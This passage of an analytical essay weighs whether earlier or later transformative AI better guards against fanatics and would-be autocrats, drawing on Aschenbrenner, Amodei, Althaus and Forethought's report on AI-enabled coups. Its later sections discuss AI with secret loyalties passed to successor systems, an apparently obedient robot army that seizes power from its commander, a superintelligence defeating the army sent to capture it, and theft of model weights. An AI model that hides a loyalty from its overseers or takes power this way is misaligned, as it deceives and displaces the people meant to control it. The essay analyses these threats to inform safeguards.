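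In the conclusion to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker (2024) gives an explanation based more on timing and resources. While Germany was winning quickly, it didn't seem to need powerful new weapons, so the research had low priority. When the war slowed in the winter of 1941–42, an evaluation found that Germany couldn't make atomic bombs in time to influence the outcome. The United States had much greater resources.

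Around the same time, the Allies made the opposite choice. Cameron Reed (2025) notes in the review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that they expanded their programme because they expected nuclear weapons to be decisive if the war went on long enough.

The Germans also made scientific mistakes. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought that Heisenberg's group never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needed and so tended to overestimate its size. A faulty measurement also led the Germans to rule out graphite for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Walker is more generous to them, arguing in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) that this was a real weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing.

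Walker claims that nobody in Britain or America had a comprehensive understanding of bomb physics by the summer of 1942 either. Reed disagrees, and points to several Allied studies that had already covered critical mass, explosive yield and practical engineering. The earliest was a March 1940 memorandum by Peierls and Otto Frisch, both refugees from Nazism. Their memorandum is probably the best evidence for the talent argument, since the Nazis had driven away people who then helped their enemies see that a bomb was practical.

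Reed describes the more flattering explanation, that the German scientists held back on purpose, as a story that detained scientists began concocting after they heard about Hiroshima. If true, it would help the case against fanaticism, because a regime that can't trust its best scientists has a serious handicap. The Deutsches Museum, in an overview of Walker's work, says Heisenberg told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that atomic bombs were feasible and that Germany was working on them. A more sympathetic account, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), makes the weaker claim that Heisenberg was relieved when the decision not to pursue a bomb spared him a moral choice.

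Some of the regime's problems had more to do with dictatorship than with ideology. HistoryNet describes a mess of competing bureaucracies, which Hitler kept divided so that he could settle every major dispute himself. A dictator with no ideology might do the same.

Reed concludes that "politics, ideology and animosities" ruined what could have been a technically better programme, but that the chance of a German bomb was always remote. This seems fair. Even a more tolerant Germany, fighting the same war with the same resources, would probably have failed. The expulsions may have mattered more by strengthening the Allies than by weakening the German programme. The Allies didn't know how far behind Germany was, and according to Reed's account of Walker's argument, fear of a German bomb spurred on their own project.

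### How extremists can make up for their handicaps

Althaus and colleagues don't think that fanatics are bound to lose. A regime can limit the damage from its dogma by keeping it out of areas where the regime needs results, which they call "pragmatic compartmentalization". Nazi Germany, for example, built the V-2 rocket and was willing to use Heisenberg's physics, which some of its supporters wanted to ban. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy.

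Theft is a bigger problem for the argument. A closed society can let an open one pay for the research and then copy the result. With AI, this could mean stealing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. The thief wouldn't need the scientific culture that produced them. The further ahead open societies get, the more valuable their secrets become, so some of their progress could help closed societies.

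Fanatics will also use violence that others won't. Lenin, Mao and the founders of Iran's Islamic Republic came to power through violent revolutions. After his 1923 coup failed, Hitler turned to elections, but he still used terror to dismantle German democracy. Fanatics also make more believable threats, which gives them an advantage in negotiations. But ruthlessness doesn't always help. Althaus and colleagues note that lethal experiments on prisoners haven't given any regime a large advantage so far.

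Military spending can make up for some economic weakness. Full democracies spend about 40 percent less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do, on average. North Korea has a GDP of about $30 billion and probably spends around a quarter of it on its military and nuclear programme. That comes to about $7.5 billion a year, which the American economy produces in less than two and a half hours. Yet this spending has given North Korea nuclear weapons and a good deal of protection from foreign intervention, so even a small, poor state can become very hard to remove if it puts its military ahead of almost everything else.

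Population growth could favour some extremists as well. Religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people, and the difference is growing as global birth rates fall. This advantage compounds too, although it would take generations to matter much and not all the children will share their parents' beliefs.

The current count of fanatical states could also go out of date quickly. Fewer than 25 years passed between the founding of the Nazi party and the Holocaust. The Nazis and Communists together won 13 percent of the German vote in 1928, before the Great Depression, and 56 percent by 1933. Althaus and colleagues worry that AI could cause upheaval on a similar or larger scale, as people look for certainty while the institutions they relied on collapse. If so, the years just before transformative AI might be unusually good for new extremist movements, and a longer wait would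 add more of those years.

### What a growth advantage is worth

We can use a small calculation to check how much the compounding matters. If liberal democracies have 75 percent of world GDP, they are three times as rich as everyone else combined. Suppose that their economies grow by 3 percent a year and the others by 2 percent. After 30 years, the ratio would be:

3 × (1.03 / 1.02)³⁰ ≈ 4.0

Now suppose that the democracies grow by 2 percent and the others by 4 percent:

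3 × (1.02 / 1.04)³⁰ ≈ 1.7

The table also gives the ratios after five years.

| Growth of the democratic bloc | Ratio now | After 5 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point faster than rivals | 3.00 | 3.15 | 4.02 |
| Two points slower than rivals | 3.00 | 2.72 | 1.68 |

The argument that later is safer holds only if open societies grow faster than their rivals. Whether they do is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by listing the disadvantages of dogma. If open societies grow more slowly, waiting makes their position worse.

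The argument also depends on a long wait. An extra percentage point of annual growth barely changes the ratio over five years, so it would matter little if transformative AI arrived by 2030 and much more if it took until the 2050s.

The slow-growth case looks worse when military budgets are compared. If the 40 percent gap in spending applies to each side's military share of income, the democracies' military budget today would be 1.8 times their rivals'. After 30 years of slower growth, the budgets would be about equal, even though the democracies would still be much richer.

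But fanatical states are only a small part of the world outside the liberal democracies. The three clearly fanatical states produce 0.5 percent of world GDP, and the liberal democracies produce about 150 times as much. Even if the democracies grew two percentage points a year more slowly, those states would need more than 250 years to catch up. Most of the remaining output comes from countries in neither group, and China is by far the most important of these. Althaus and colleagues describe its government as authoritarian and hostile to democratic principles, but also as pragmatic and far from truly fanatical, so the handicaps of fanaticism should apply to it only weakly. Whether China overtakes the democracies or stagnates, the outcome would neither refute nor confirm their claims about fanatics.

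A fanatical group is therefore unlikely to win by outgrowing its rivals. It could gain power much faster by taking over a country that was already rich, as the Nazis did, or by taking control of a leading AI company or stealing its work. Waiting helps only if no extremist group gains control of frontier AI in the meantime. If the chance of that were 1 percent a year, the chance of it happening within 30 years would be about 26 percent, even if the democracies grew faster the whole time.

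## The view that sooner is safer because open societies lead now

If an extremist group might gain control of frontier AI in any given year, the total risk grows the longer transformative AI takes to arrive. Some people conclude that it should arrive while open societies still lead. The leading developers are American, their lead might shrink, and whoever builds it first could shape what follows.

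In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues agree that open societies lead in AI now. They list OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as leaders, all based mainly in the United States, and think it's next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up. But they call this democratic leadership fragile, because China could erode it and the United States might not remain a liberal democracy.

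The argument favours an early date only if the lead is shrinking. If it were growing, the same reasoning would favour waiting.

### What a lead could buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares superintelligence to the technology that won the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

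Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At a century per decade, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap in the Gulf War, but a two-month lead would equal only 20 months. Military technology would have to advance 120 times faster than usual for a two-month lead to equal 20 years.

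Aschenbrenner says a lead of months could be enough if AI improves very quickly, because the first superintelligent AI might shut down rival militaries by hacking them before anyone had time to build new weapons. He also thinks nuclear weapons wouldn't protect those rivals, since better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that nuclear deterrence might still work but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. A country might also fall to AI surveillance and propaganda without any obvious moment for a nuclear response.

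Winning battles doesn't always give the winner control, though. The coalition that crushed Iraq's army left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another twelve years. The United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021, although its economy was vastly larger than its opponent's. Obedient robots might make an occupation much easier, but the Gulf War isn't evidence that they would.

Aschenbrenner thought the lead might shrink because he expected China to outbuild the United States and steal American algorithms. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Its best domestic AI chips seemed only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. He also thought security at American labs was poor enough to make infiltration trivial.

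But he also expected Western labs to develop better algorithms, an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. He thought this would give the United States a fairly comfortable lead if the labs could keep their secrets. So his argument supports better security at least as strongly as it supports an earlier date.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to have a big enough lead to "cash in" if AI becomes hard to control, instead of racing at full speed to the end. The leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A six-month pause would leave a developer with a two-year lead still eighteen months ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead four months behind.

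He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful". Cold War arms control was fairly stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated couldn't gain much from a crash programme. An AI treaty would be less stable if a few months' lead were decisive, because a country could then win outright by cheating.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. The United States would leave them alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and limits on who could have the technology. He thinks they would agree because they'd know they had lost. But he also expects huge incentives to strike first, including by disabling the leader's data centres before its lead grows. The most dangerous moment could therefore be when a rival realises it has lost.

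Even if a deal like Aschenbrenner's prevented a worldwide lock-in, it might also leave the Chinese government with AI good enough to make its rule over 1.4 billion people permanent. Amodei worries about this outcome even in a balanced world, where several powers can't conquer one another but each can repress its own people.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, should gain an advantage in AI and then share the benefits. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also cooperate on defence, safety rules and medical approvals, and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home.

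The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants membership to become so attractive, and exclusion so disadvantageous, that ideally the whole world would join.

This would at least give outsiders a way to join, which a purely American victory might not. It would also make it harder for one government to decide everything, if the other members had real influence. If one member owned nearly all the frontier AI, the others might have little more than a promise of influence.

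In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call this strategy the "entente", while others privately call it "crush China". He argues that it is fundamentally flawed and harms American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The strategy would certainly fail if democracies couldn't control the AI they used to win.

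### Going faster and holding rivals back

A country can increase its lead by speeding up its own work or by slowing down its rival's, and people often discuss the two as if they were one policy. Suppose the United States is 36 months from transformative AI and China is 48 months away. The table shows how some hypothetical policies would change those dates.

| Policy | US arrival (month) | Chinese arrival (month) | US lead (months) |
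|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| US speeds up by 6 months, China doesn't respond | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| US speeds up by 6 months, China matches it | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Chip controls delay China by 12 months | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| Same chip controls, US spends 6 months on safety | 42 | 60 | 18 |

If China keeps up, going faster makes transformative AI arrive sooner and gives the United States no advantage. The United States can instead widen its lead by slowing China down, which doesn't bring the date forward, and use some of that lead to develop AI more slowly. Someone who wants democracies to win can therefore also want AI to take longer, without contradiction.

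Amodei makes roughly this argument for restricting chip sales. He told ChinaTalk that his concern about racing and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", because if the United States and China are equally advanced at every stage, it makes sense for both to keep racing. In September 2026 he also called for American AI companies to slow down.

Amodei describes chips and chip-making tools as the biggest bottleneck for powerful AI. He says China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. Opponents of export controls argue that selling American technology abroad helps America win the wider economic competition. Amodei compares this argument to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

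A better objection is that controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and get more out of each chip, so they might work for five years but leave China stronger after fifteen. That would be a good trade if transformative AI arrives in two years but a bad one if it arrives in the 2040s. Amodei's case for controls depends partly on his forecast that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two.

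The US government has pursued both approaches. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for faster data centre construction, more exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. By June 2026, Amodei supported two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step towards tighter controls. He also welcomed an executive order that moved slightly towards a greater government role in AI, but he wanted mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models. A country that adopted his whole programme might slow itself down as well as its rivals.

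Aschenbrenner and Amodei both have a financial interest in people believing them. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. According to The Decoder, critics accuse Amodei's company, Anthropic, of stoking fear to limit competition and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. None of this shows that either man is wrong, but Amodei's claims about chips deserve an independent check, because the chip policy he supports would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

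### Why delay might add competitors

Another argument for an early arrival is that fewer groups could afford to build a dangerous system. The cost of a given AI capability tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve. If building a dangerous system costs $10 billion today, only a few companies and states can afford it. If the price halves every year, it will fall to about $10 million in ten years, which a rich cult could afford.

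Aschenbrenner thinks destruction has become easier throughout history and will become much easier after superintelligence. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, and he suspects that it is limited mainly by its small number of top scientists, a limit that millions of AI scientists would remove.

Amodei also worries that AI could give a disturbed loner who wants to kill millions of people the skill to do it. Those who have the skill now, such as trained virologists, usually have careers to lose and no such wish. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but it couldn't make a contagious weapon. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

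This is a serious argument about mass killing but a weaker one about lock-in. A pathogen can kill people no matter how advanced everybody else is, whereas a group that wants to dominate the world has to be stronger than everybody else. A cult that could afford ten-year-old AI would face governments with ten more years of progress.

The reason for the delay also matters. If governments ban transformative AI for ten years while chips and algorithms keep improving, many groups might be able to build it at once when the ban ends or fails, including some that couldn't have competed earlier. But if AI arrives ten years later because it was harder to invent than people expected, there is no cheap version for a small group to build in the meantime.

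If transformative AI arrives early, the cost of building it will still fall, and probably faster, because AI can help design better chips and algorithms. An early winner could limit the number of competitors only by preventing others from building the same technology, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the United States to enforce limits on it. That enforcement might require the kind of surveillance that Caplan fears a totalitarian movement could take over.

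### Beating China isn't the same as stopping fanatics

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival. But Althaus and colleagues don't consider it fanatical. They think its secularism makes some of the worst religious motives less likely, and they guess that only 5 to 25 percent of its more than 100 million members are true believers. In one 2023 analysis, 40 percent of members believed in feng shui, which fits poorly with Marxism.

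A Chinese victory, which an American one would prevent, would therefore differ from the victory of a Hitler or a Pol Pot. The three states that Althaus and colleagues do call fanatical aren't close to the frontier of AI development, and their best chance of getting transformative AI is probably to steal it. Aschenbrenner warns that North Korea or Iran could steal the AI if labs don't protect it. A rushed American project with poor security might beat China but let a fanatical state steal its AI.

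There are still reasons to care about China. Althaus and colleagues think it's comparatively easy for an authoritarian state to become totalitarian, because it already has the institutions of central control. A future leader could be much more ideological than the present one, and even a ruler who isn't a fanatic could want permanent power.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest concern because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance. None of these requires fanaticism. He also says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims, so critics ask why this makes China a threat to other countries, since a government can repress its citizens without wanting to conquer anyone. Whether China threatens other countries affects how much they should risk to win the race.

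Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends. He also says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants people to be able to correct their mistakes. This is probably the best version of the argument. On this view, any permanent autocracy would be a disaster, even a competent and moderate one, because nobody could correct its mistakes.

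### Would a Chinese-led future be much worse?

People who expect a large difference worry that Chinese rule would stop moral progress, even if a rich and secure China gave its population comfortable lives. Moral progress depends on unpopular ideas being able to spread. Hardly anybody in 1800 would have predicted today's views about slavery or women's rights, and a government that enforces an official doctrine might prevent similar changes in the future. People with this concern point to Taiwan as evidence that the problem is the Communist Party and not Chinese culture.

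They also expect the race itself to be more dangerous if China wins. The United States is ahead now, so if China overtook it, China's lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing with little time for safety. An American lead could be larger, although the United States might not use it carefully.

Others think that if AI lets one person rule the world, that person's personality could matter more than their nationality. Possible leaders within each country may differ from each other much more than the two countries' leaders differ on average. A ruler nobody can overthrow also has less to fear from critics, so he might repress them less.

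History gives little support to the hope that a dictator will relax his rule once he is secure. Stalin carried out the Great Purge in the late 1930s, years after he had defeated his main rivals. Another secure dictator might relax, but he might also use his security to demand more.

Sceptics add that the United States could bring its own dangerous values into the future. Belief in eternal punishment, for example, has deep roots in Western religion. But at least in the survey by Althaus and colleagues, support for creating a hell was higher in China than in the United States.

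The dispute depends mostly on whether institutions would still constrain the people who control AI. If courts, elections and a free press survive, an American-led future has a way to correct its mistakes that a Chinese-led one currently lacks. If they don't, we'd be comparing two autocrats whose characters we don't know, and the case for an American victory would be much weaker.

### Winning and staying open

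Amodei calls democracies the "immune system" needed against autocracies, but warns that, like an immune system, they can turn on the people they protect. He puts democracies second on his list of concerns and says that some of their safeguards are already eroding. A handful of people might be able to run a drone army, which makes a seizure of power possible within a democracy too.

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats domestic mass surveillance and propaganda as completely off limits. But existing law might not enforce even these limits. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the constitution, and AI could work out from the recordings who was loyal.

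Amodei therefore proposes new laws. Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures instead of blindly following orders, and the government couldn't use them on its own population. Citizens facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

These safeguards take time. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in those years AI might go from an amusing toy to something as powerful as a country of geniuses. If the United States speeds up to stay ahead of China, it also has less time to pass the laws that would keep it from becoming an autocracy after it wins.

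Suppose, using invented numbers, that democracies have a 90 percent chance of arriving first if AI comes soon, and that a democracy that arrives first has a 70 percent chance of staying open. The chance of an open winner is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. If AI comes later, the chance of arriving first might fall to 80 percent while better safeguards raise the chance of staying open to 80 percent. The chance of an open winner would then be 64 percent, so the safeguards would offset the weaker lead. But if democracies backslide in the extra years and the chance of staying open falls to 60 percent, the chance of an open winner drops to 48 percent.

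## The view that the danger lies inside the leading states and companies

Even if democracies develop transformative AI first, someone inside one of them could use it to seize power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for worrying about this. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Most of these people wouldn't need to catch up with the leading developer or steal from it, because they run it or have authority over it.

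Their report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly exist within five or ten years. If such AI made one country far stronger than all the others, a coup there could amount to a takeover of the world.

### Rulers who no longer need people

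There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had even an attempt. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why by drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they want to join whoever is going to win. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect everyone else to stay loyal to the constitution, so they stay loyal too.

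Rulers also need cooperation after they take power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

An elected leader can instead remove the checks on his power one at a time, as in Venezuela. Davidson calls this an executive coup and thinks mature democracies are less well protected against it. But even this leader relies on a coalition of officials and supporters, many of whom have limits on what they'll do for him.

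Forethought argues that AI could remove limits on a ruler's power by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. The ruler could even replace the people who helped him seize power. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Such a coup would be easier if AI were openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to somebody, or if a small group had exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

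Open loyalty could arise without a conspiracy. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its actions legal. If robots replace the operators, a president could argue that the robots should obey him because he's the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, because it doesn't address robot armies.

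The alternative is a robot that sometimes refuses an order even when its commander insists the order is legal. People may be reluctant to trust a robot with that judgment. It's also unclear what the robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is. If a war seems close, governments might deploy such robots before anybody has answered these questions.

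An AI might also serve somebody secretly. In 2025, building a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system would have taken a lot of technical work, and other staff would probably have noticed. Forethought expects this to become easier if AI takes over AI research, since a chief executive might then have few human colleagues left to notice. Systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to their successors, including ones that the government later buys. Detection methods should improve too, but an outside auditor might have much weaker AI than the company it was auditing.

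One reason a company could have exclusive access to powerful AI is that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to improve much faster, a lead of a few months could put a company far ahead of everyone else. Forethought estimates that one company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI by 2030, if AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. For safety reasons, the company might restrict the most dangerous abilities to a handful of people, who could then plan a coup with more help than any government has ever had.

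These conditions also reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access to very good political advice could use that advice to get AI loyal to him into the army.

A coup might succeed even if the AI only seems obedient. On AXRP, Davidson describes a president who wrongly believes that his robot army is loyal, takes over with its help, and later loses power to it. The president would fail to lock in his values, but the country would still have lost its democracy.

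### What would stop a coup

Forethought proposes several rules for the use of AI. The table shows the main ones and what each would prevent.

| Rule | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| AI follows the law and won't help people break it | Coups of every kind |
| No single person can command enough military AI for a coup | A leader ordering an automated army to seize power |
| AI refuses to help anyone bypass a developer's security or add hidden loyalties | Secretly loyal military AI |
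| The armed forces use AI from several independent developers | One developer secretly controlling the whole army |
| Defenders get the strongest hacking AI first | A plotter hacking military systems |
| Government bodies oversee AI weapons development | Somebody secretly building a private army |
| Many people have access to AI that is good at strategy | One group outplanning everybody else |
| Government AI can't serve a party's interests | Those in office gradually removing the checks on their power |

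To enforce these rules, Forethought wants independent auditors to check each AI model for hidden loyalties, with access to its internals, training data and ideally its training code. Companies would need security that holds against their own senior executives, who could otherwise demand a version of the AI without safeguards. Testers would try to defeat all these protections at once, under realistic conditions.

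If only one group can use a dangerous AI capability, it can stage a coup much more easily, but if everyone can use it, so can terrorists and hostile states. Forethought proposes sharing each capability as widely as is safe. Several government bodies would oversee AI that can design weapons, and the public would have no access to it. Almost anyone could use AI that gives strategic advice.

Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless it's necessary to reduce other risks. A single project could be more secure and would reduce racing between companies, but there might be nobody outside it who understands its AI well enough to check for hidden loyalties. This is a problem for people who want the United States to pool its efforts to beat China.

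A powerful leader planning a coup could try to abolish the safeguards first, but Forethought argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone. A government can't change a contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and people who are used to receiving information about AI projects would object to losing it. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists, who would seize power if an easy chance came up but wouldn't work for years to create one.

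Its most hopeful argument is that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to make a seizure difficult for everyone. This seems weaker, because the president of the United States and the head of a leading AI company presumably have a fairly good idea that it could be them.

### Why the date matters

Safeguards against an AI-assisted coup have to exist before AI can meaningfully help with one. If transformative AI arrives early, there is less time to write laws, train auditors and work out who should command military AI. Companies could change their internal policies faster than legislatures could pass laws, but they could also reverse those changes faster.

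Rapid progress would make this danger worse, whenever transformative AI arrives. The first developer to automate its own research might pull far ahead of the auditors and competitors who are supposed to keep it in check. An early arrival with a fast takeoff is therefore the hardest case, because few rules would be in place and there would be little time to add any once the danger became obvious.

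A later arrival gives people time to prepare, although they might not use it. It might also leave fewer companies at the frontier, because building the best AI has been getting more expensive, even though matching older AI gets cheaper over time. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

A delay also gives elected leaders more time to weaken the courts and legislatures that would have to enforce the safeguards. AI could help them do this long before it becomes transformative. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour could let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. If the state could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, its leaders would also have less reason to care what citizens thought, a familiar problem in countries that depend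 on oil revenue.

Of these effects, Forethought stresses the shortage of time to prepare. It says AI could make backsliding worse, but doesn't use backsliding as an argument for building AI sooner. That seems reasonable for a country with healthy institutions, which could use the extra years to prepare, but in a country whose leader is already dismantling the courts, those years might mostly benefit him.

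### Would superintelligence end democracy anyway?

Michael Dickens thinks good rules probably won't be enough. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lead to a de facto global dictatorship, whether a democracy or a totalitarian state built it, and even if the AI was aligned.

He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA can refuse. Democracy would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI".

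In one of the two exceptions Dickens allows, AI progresses slowly, many people control it at every stage, and no new generation can defeat all the copies of the previous one.

Whether this works depends on how much better each generation is. Suppose a company runs its newest AI on 20 percent of the world's computing power, while everyone else runs the previous generation on the other 80 percent. If the new AI is twice as effective per chip, the company has the equivalent of 40 against their 80, so the others can resist it together. If the new AI is eight times as effective, the company has 160 against their 80.

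This is crude, because a smarter AI might find a weakness that no number of less capable copies would notice. But it shows what sharing the new AI could achieve. If the others could use it too, the company would be back to 20 against 80, however good the AI was.

Dickens thinks distributing AI widely is probably not worth the extra risk of misuse and accidents. But he doesn't consider the compromise Forethought proposes, in which auditors, legislators and several government bodies get access but the general public doesn't. He may be right that this won't happen by default, but political action could still bring it about.

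A commenter under his essay also objected that there are dozens of serious AI developers in rival countries, that data centres depend on their host country for energy and workers, and that people inside an organisation often sabotage or expose an illegitimate power grab. The last objection is the weakest, because it relies on the human staff that Forethought expects AI to replace. The dependence on the host country might last longer, since even a brilliant AI would need time to build power stations and robots.

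The other exception is a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate civil liberties. This would move the critical moment to the AI's training, when its developers might still be weak enough for the law to constrain them. But nobody could be allowed to switch the protection off, so a mistake in designing it would be permanent. Dickens also worries that locking in liberal democracy might prevent people from ever adopting a better system.

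### Should AI obey anybody?

Some people object altogether to intent-aligned AI if a narrow group would control it. They think AI with the wrong goals is mainly dangerous during the transition, because the danger falls sharply once developers learn how to avoid building it. But they think intent-aligned AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists. Its first operators might be kind, but they could change their minds or have worse successors, and sooner or later somebody would probably abuse it.

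On this view, legal limits on how leaders use AI wouldn't solve the problem. A leader could ignore the limits, and an AI that obeys him wouldn't resist, just like an army that puts his wishes above the law.

The proposed alternative is AI that works more like a university or a constitutional court. It would benefit the public, respect people's rights, and have enough independence to resist a takeover by any individual. Universities have norms that make it harder for powerful people to use them for personal ends. A state or a private company could own the AI, just as either can own a power grid. Developers might have to build it this way from the start, because it would be hard to persuade people who already had obedient AI to give it up.

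This is a good argument against giving one person control, but there are options between that and an AI that answers to nobody. Forethought suggests that several officials could have to approve any order to a large group of autonomous weapons, and that a court could veto it. The weapons would still obey people, but no single person could use them for a coup. This isn't a permanent solution, because the officials could conspire, or one of them could replace the others with his friends. But a plotter would still have to win over other people, which is the check that AI threatens to remove.

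Dividing control of AI among several powers might be less stable than dividing it within one country. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when somebody has used a nuclear weapon. A hostile use of AI could be secret and deniable, so it would be harder to deter.

Independent AI also has a lock-in problem. Somebody would have to choose its values, and the AI would then protect them from everyone else, including people who later discovered that those values were wrong.

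### How likely is the plotter to be an extremist?

Forethought's argument doesn't require the plotter to be a fanatic. On AXRP, Davidson says that very many people want more power, while few want everybody to die. This is partly why he ranks AI-enabled coups as a greater risk than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he adds that he hasn't thought about that comparison in depth. The only risk he considers more important than AI-enabled coups is AI itself taking over.

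In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics are more likely to try to seize power violently and are probably better at it. Fanatics despise compromise and want total victory. Their followers are loyal to one another and sometimes willing to die, while their opponents may be divided and self-interested. Very kind people are unlikely to want to stage a coup and would probably be bad at it.

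Their evidence is that most fanatics who came to power did so through coups or revolutions. We can't infer from this how many of the people who seize power are fanatics. To find out, we'd have to go through the 200 or more successful coups since 1950 and check what each leader believed.

Althaus and colleagues say that fanatics and malevolent people "might only be somewhat more likely to attempt coups", because other people can act out of ambition or a belief that they have no choice. AI might also make it possible to seize power with very little violence, which would attract people who would never start a civil war.

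The main concern is what happens after a coup. If 2 percent of the people in a position to stage a coup were fanatics, and each was three times as likely as anyone else to carry one out successfully, fanatics would lead about 6 percent of successful coups. But if a fanatical dictator did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, fanatics would account for about 86 percent of the expected harm. So fanatics could be the main reason to worry even if the plotter probably won't be one. This result depends heavily on the figure of 100, though, and nobody knows what that figure should be.

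AI might also reduce the advantage that fanatics have often gained from devoted followers, because anyone who controlled obedient AI would have equally dependable help. Davidson says that today's would-be autocrats need an ideology to rally supporters, and AI could make this unnecessary. The leader of an AI-enabled coup might therefore be less ideological than Lenin or Mao. He might also have extreme views that he hid when he needed other people's help.

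Heads of government and company executives also needed the support of voters, parties, boards or investors, who would probably reject most open fanatics. Althaus and colleagues complain that some AI companies have leaders who have shown "erratic judgment or questionable character", but those traits aren't the same as fanaticism. If a fanatic reached such a position, Forethought's safeguards might work less well against him than against an opportunist, because he would be more willing to spend years getting around them.

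### The safeguards of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their AI during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee all this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

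The accord could help a little because it includes outside auditors and independent board committees, which are both on Forethought's list. But the passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) are about cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that hacks into systems in unintended ways, and they don't mention a person using AI to seize power.

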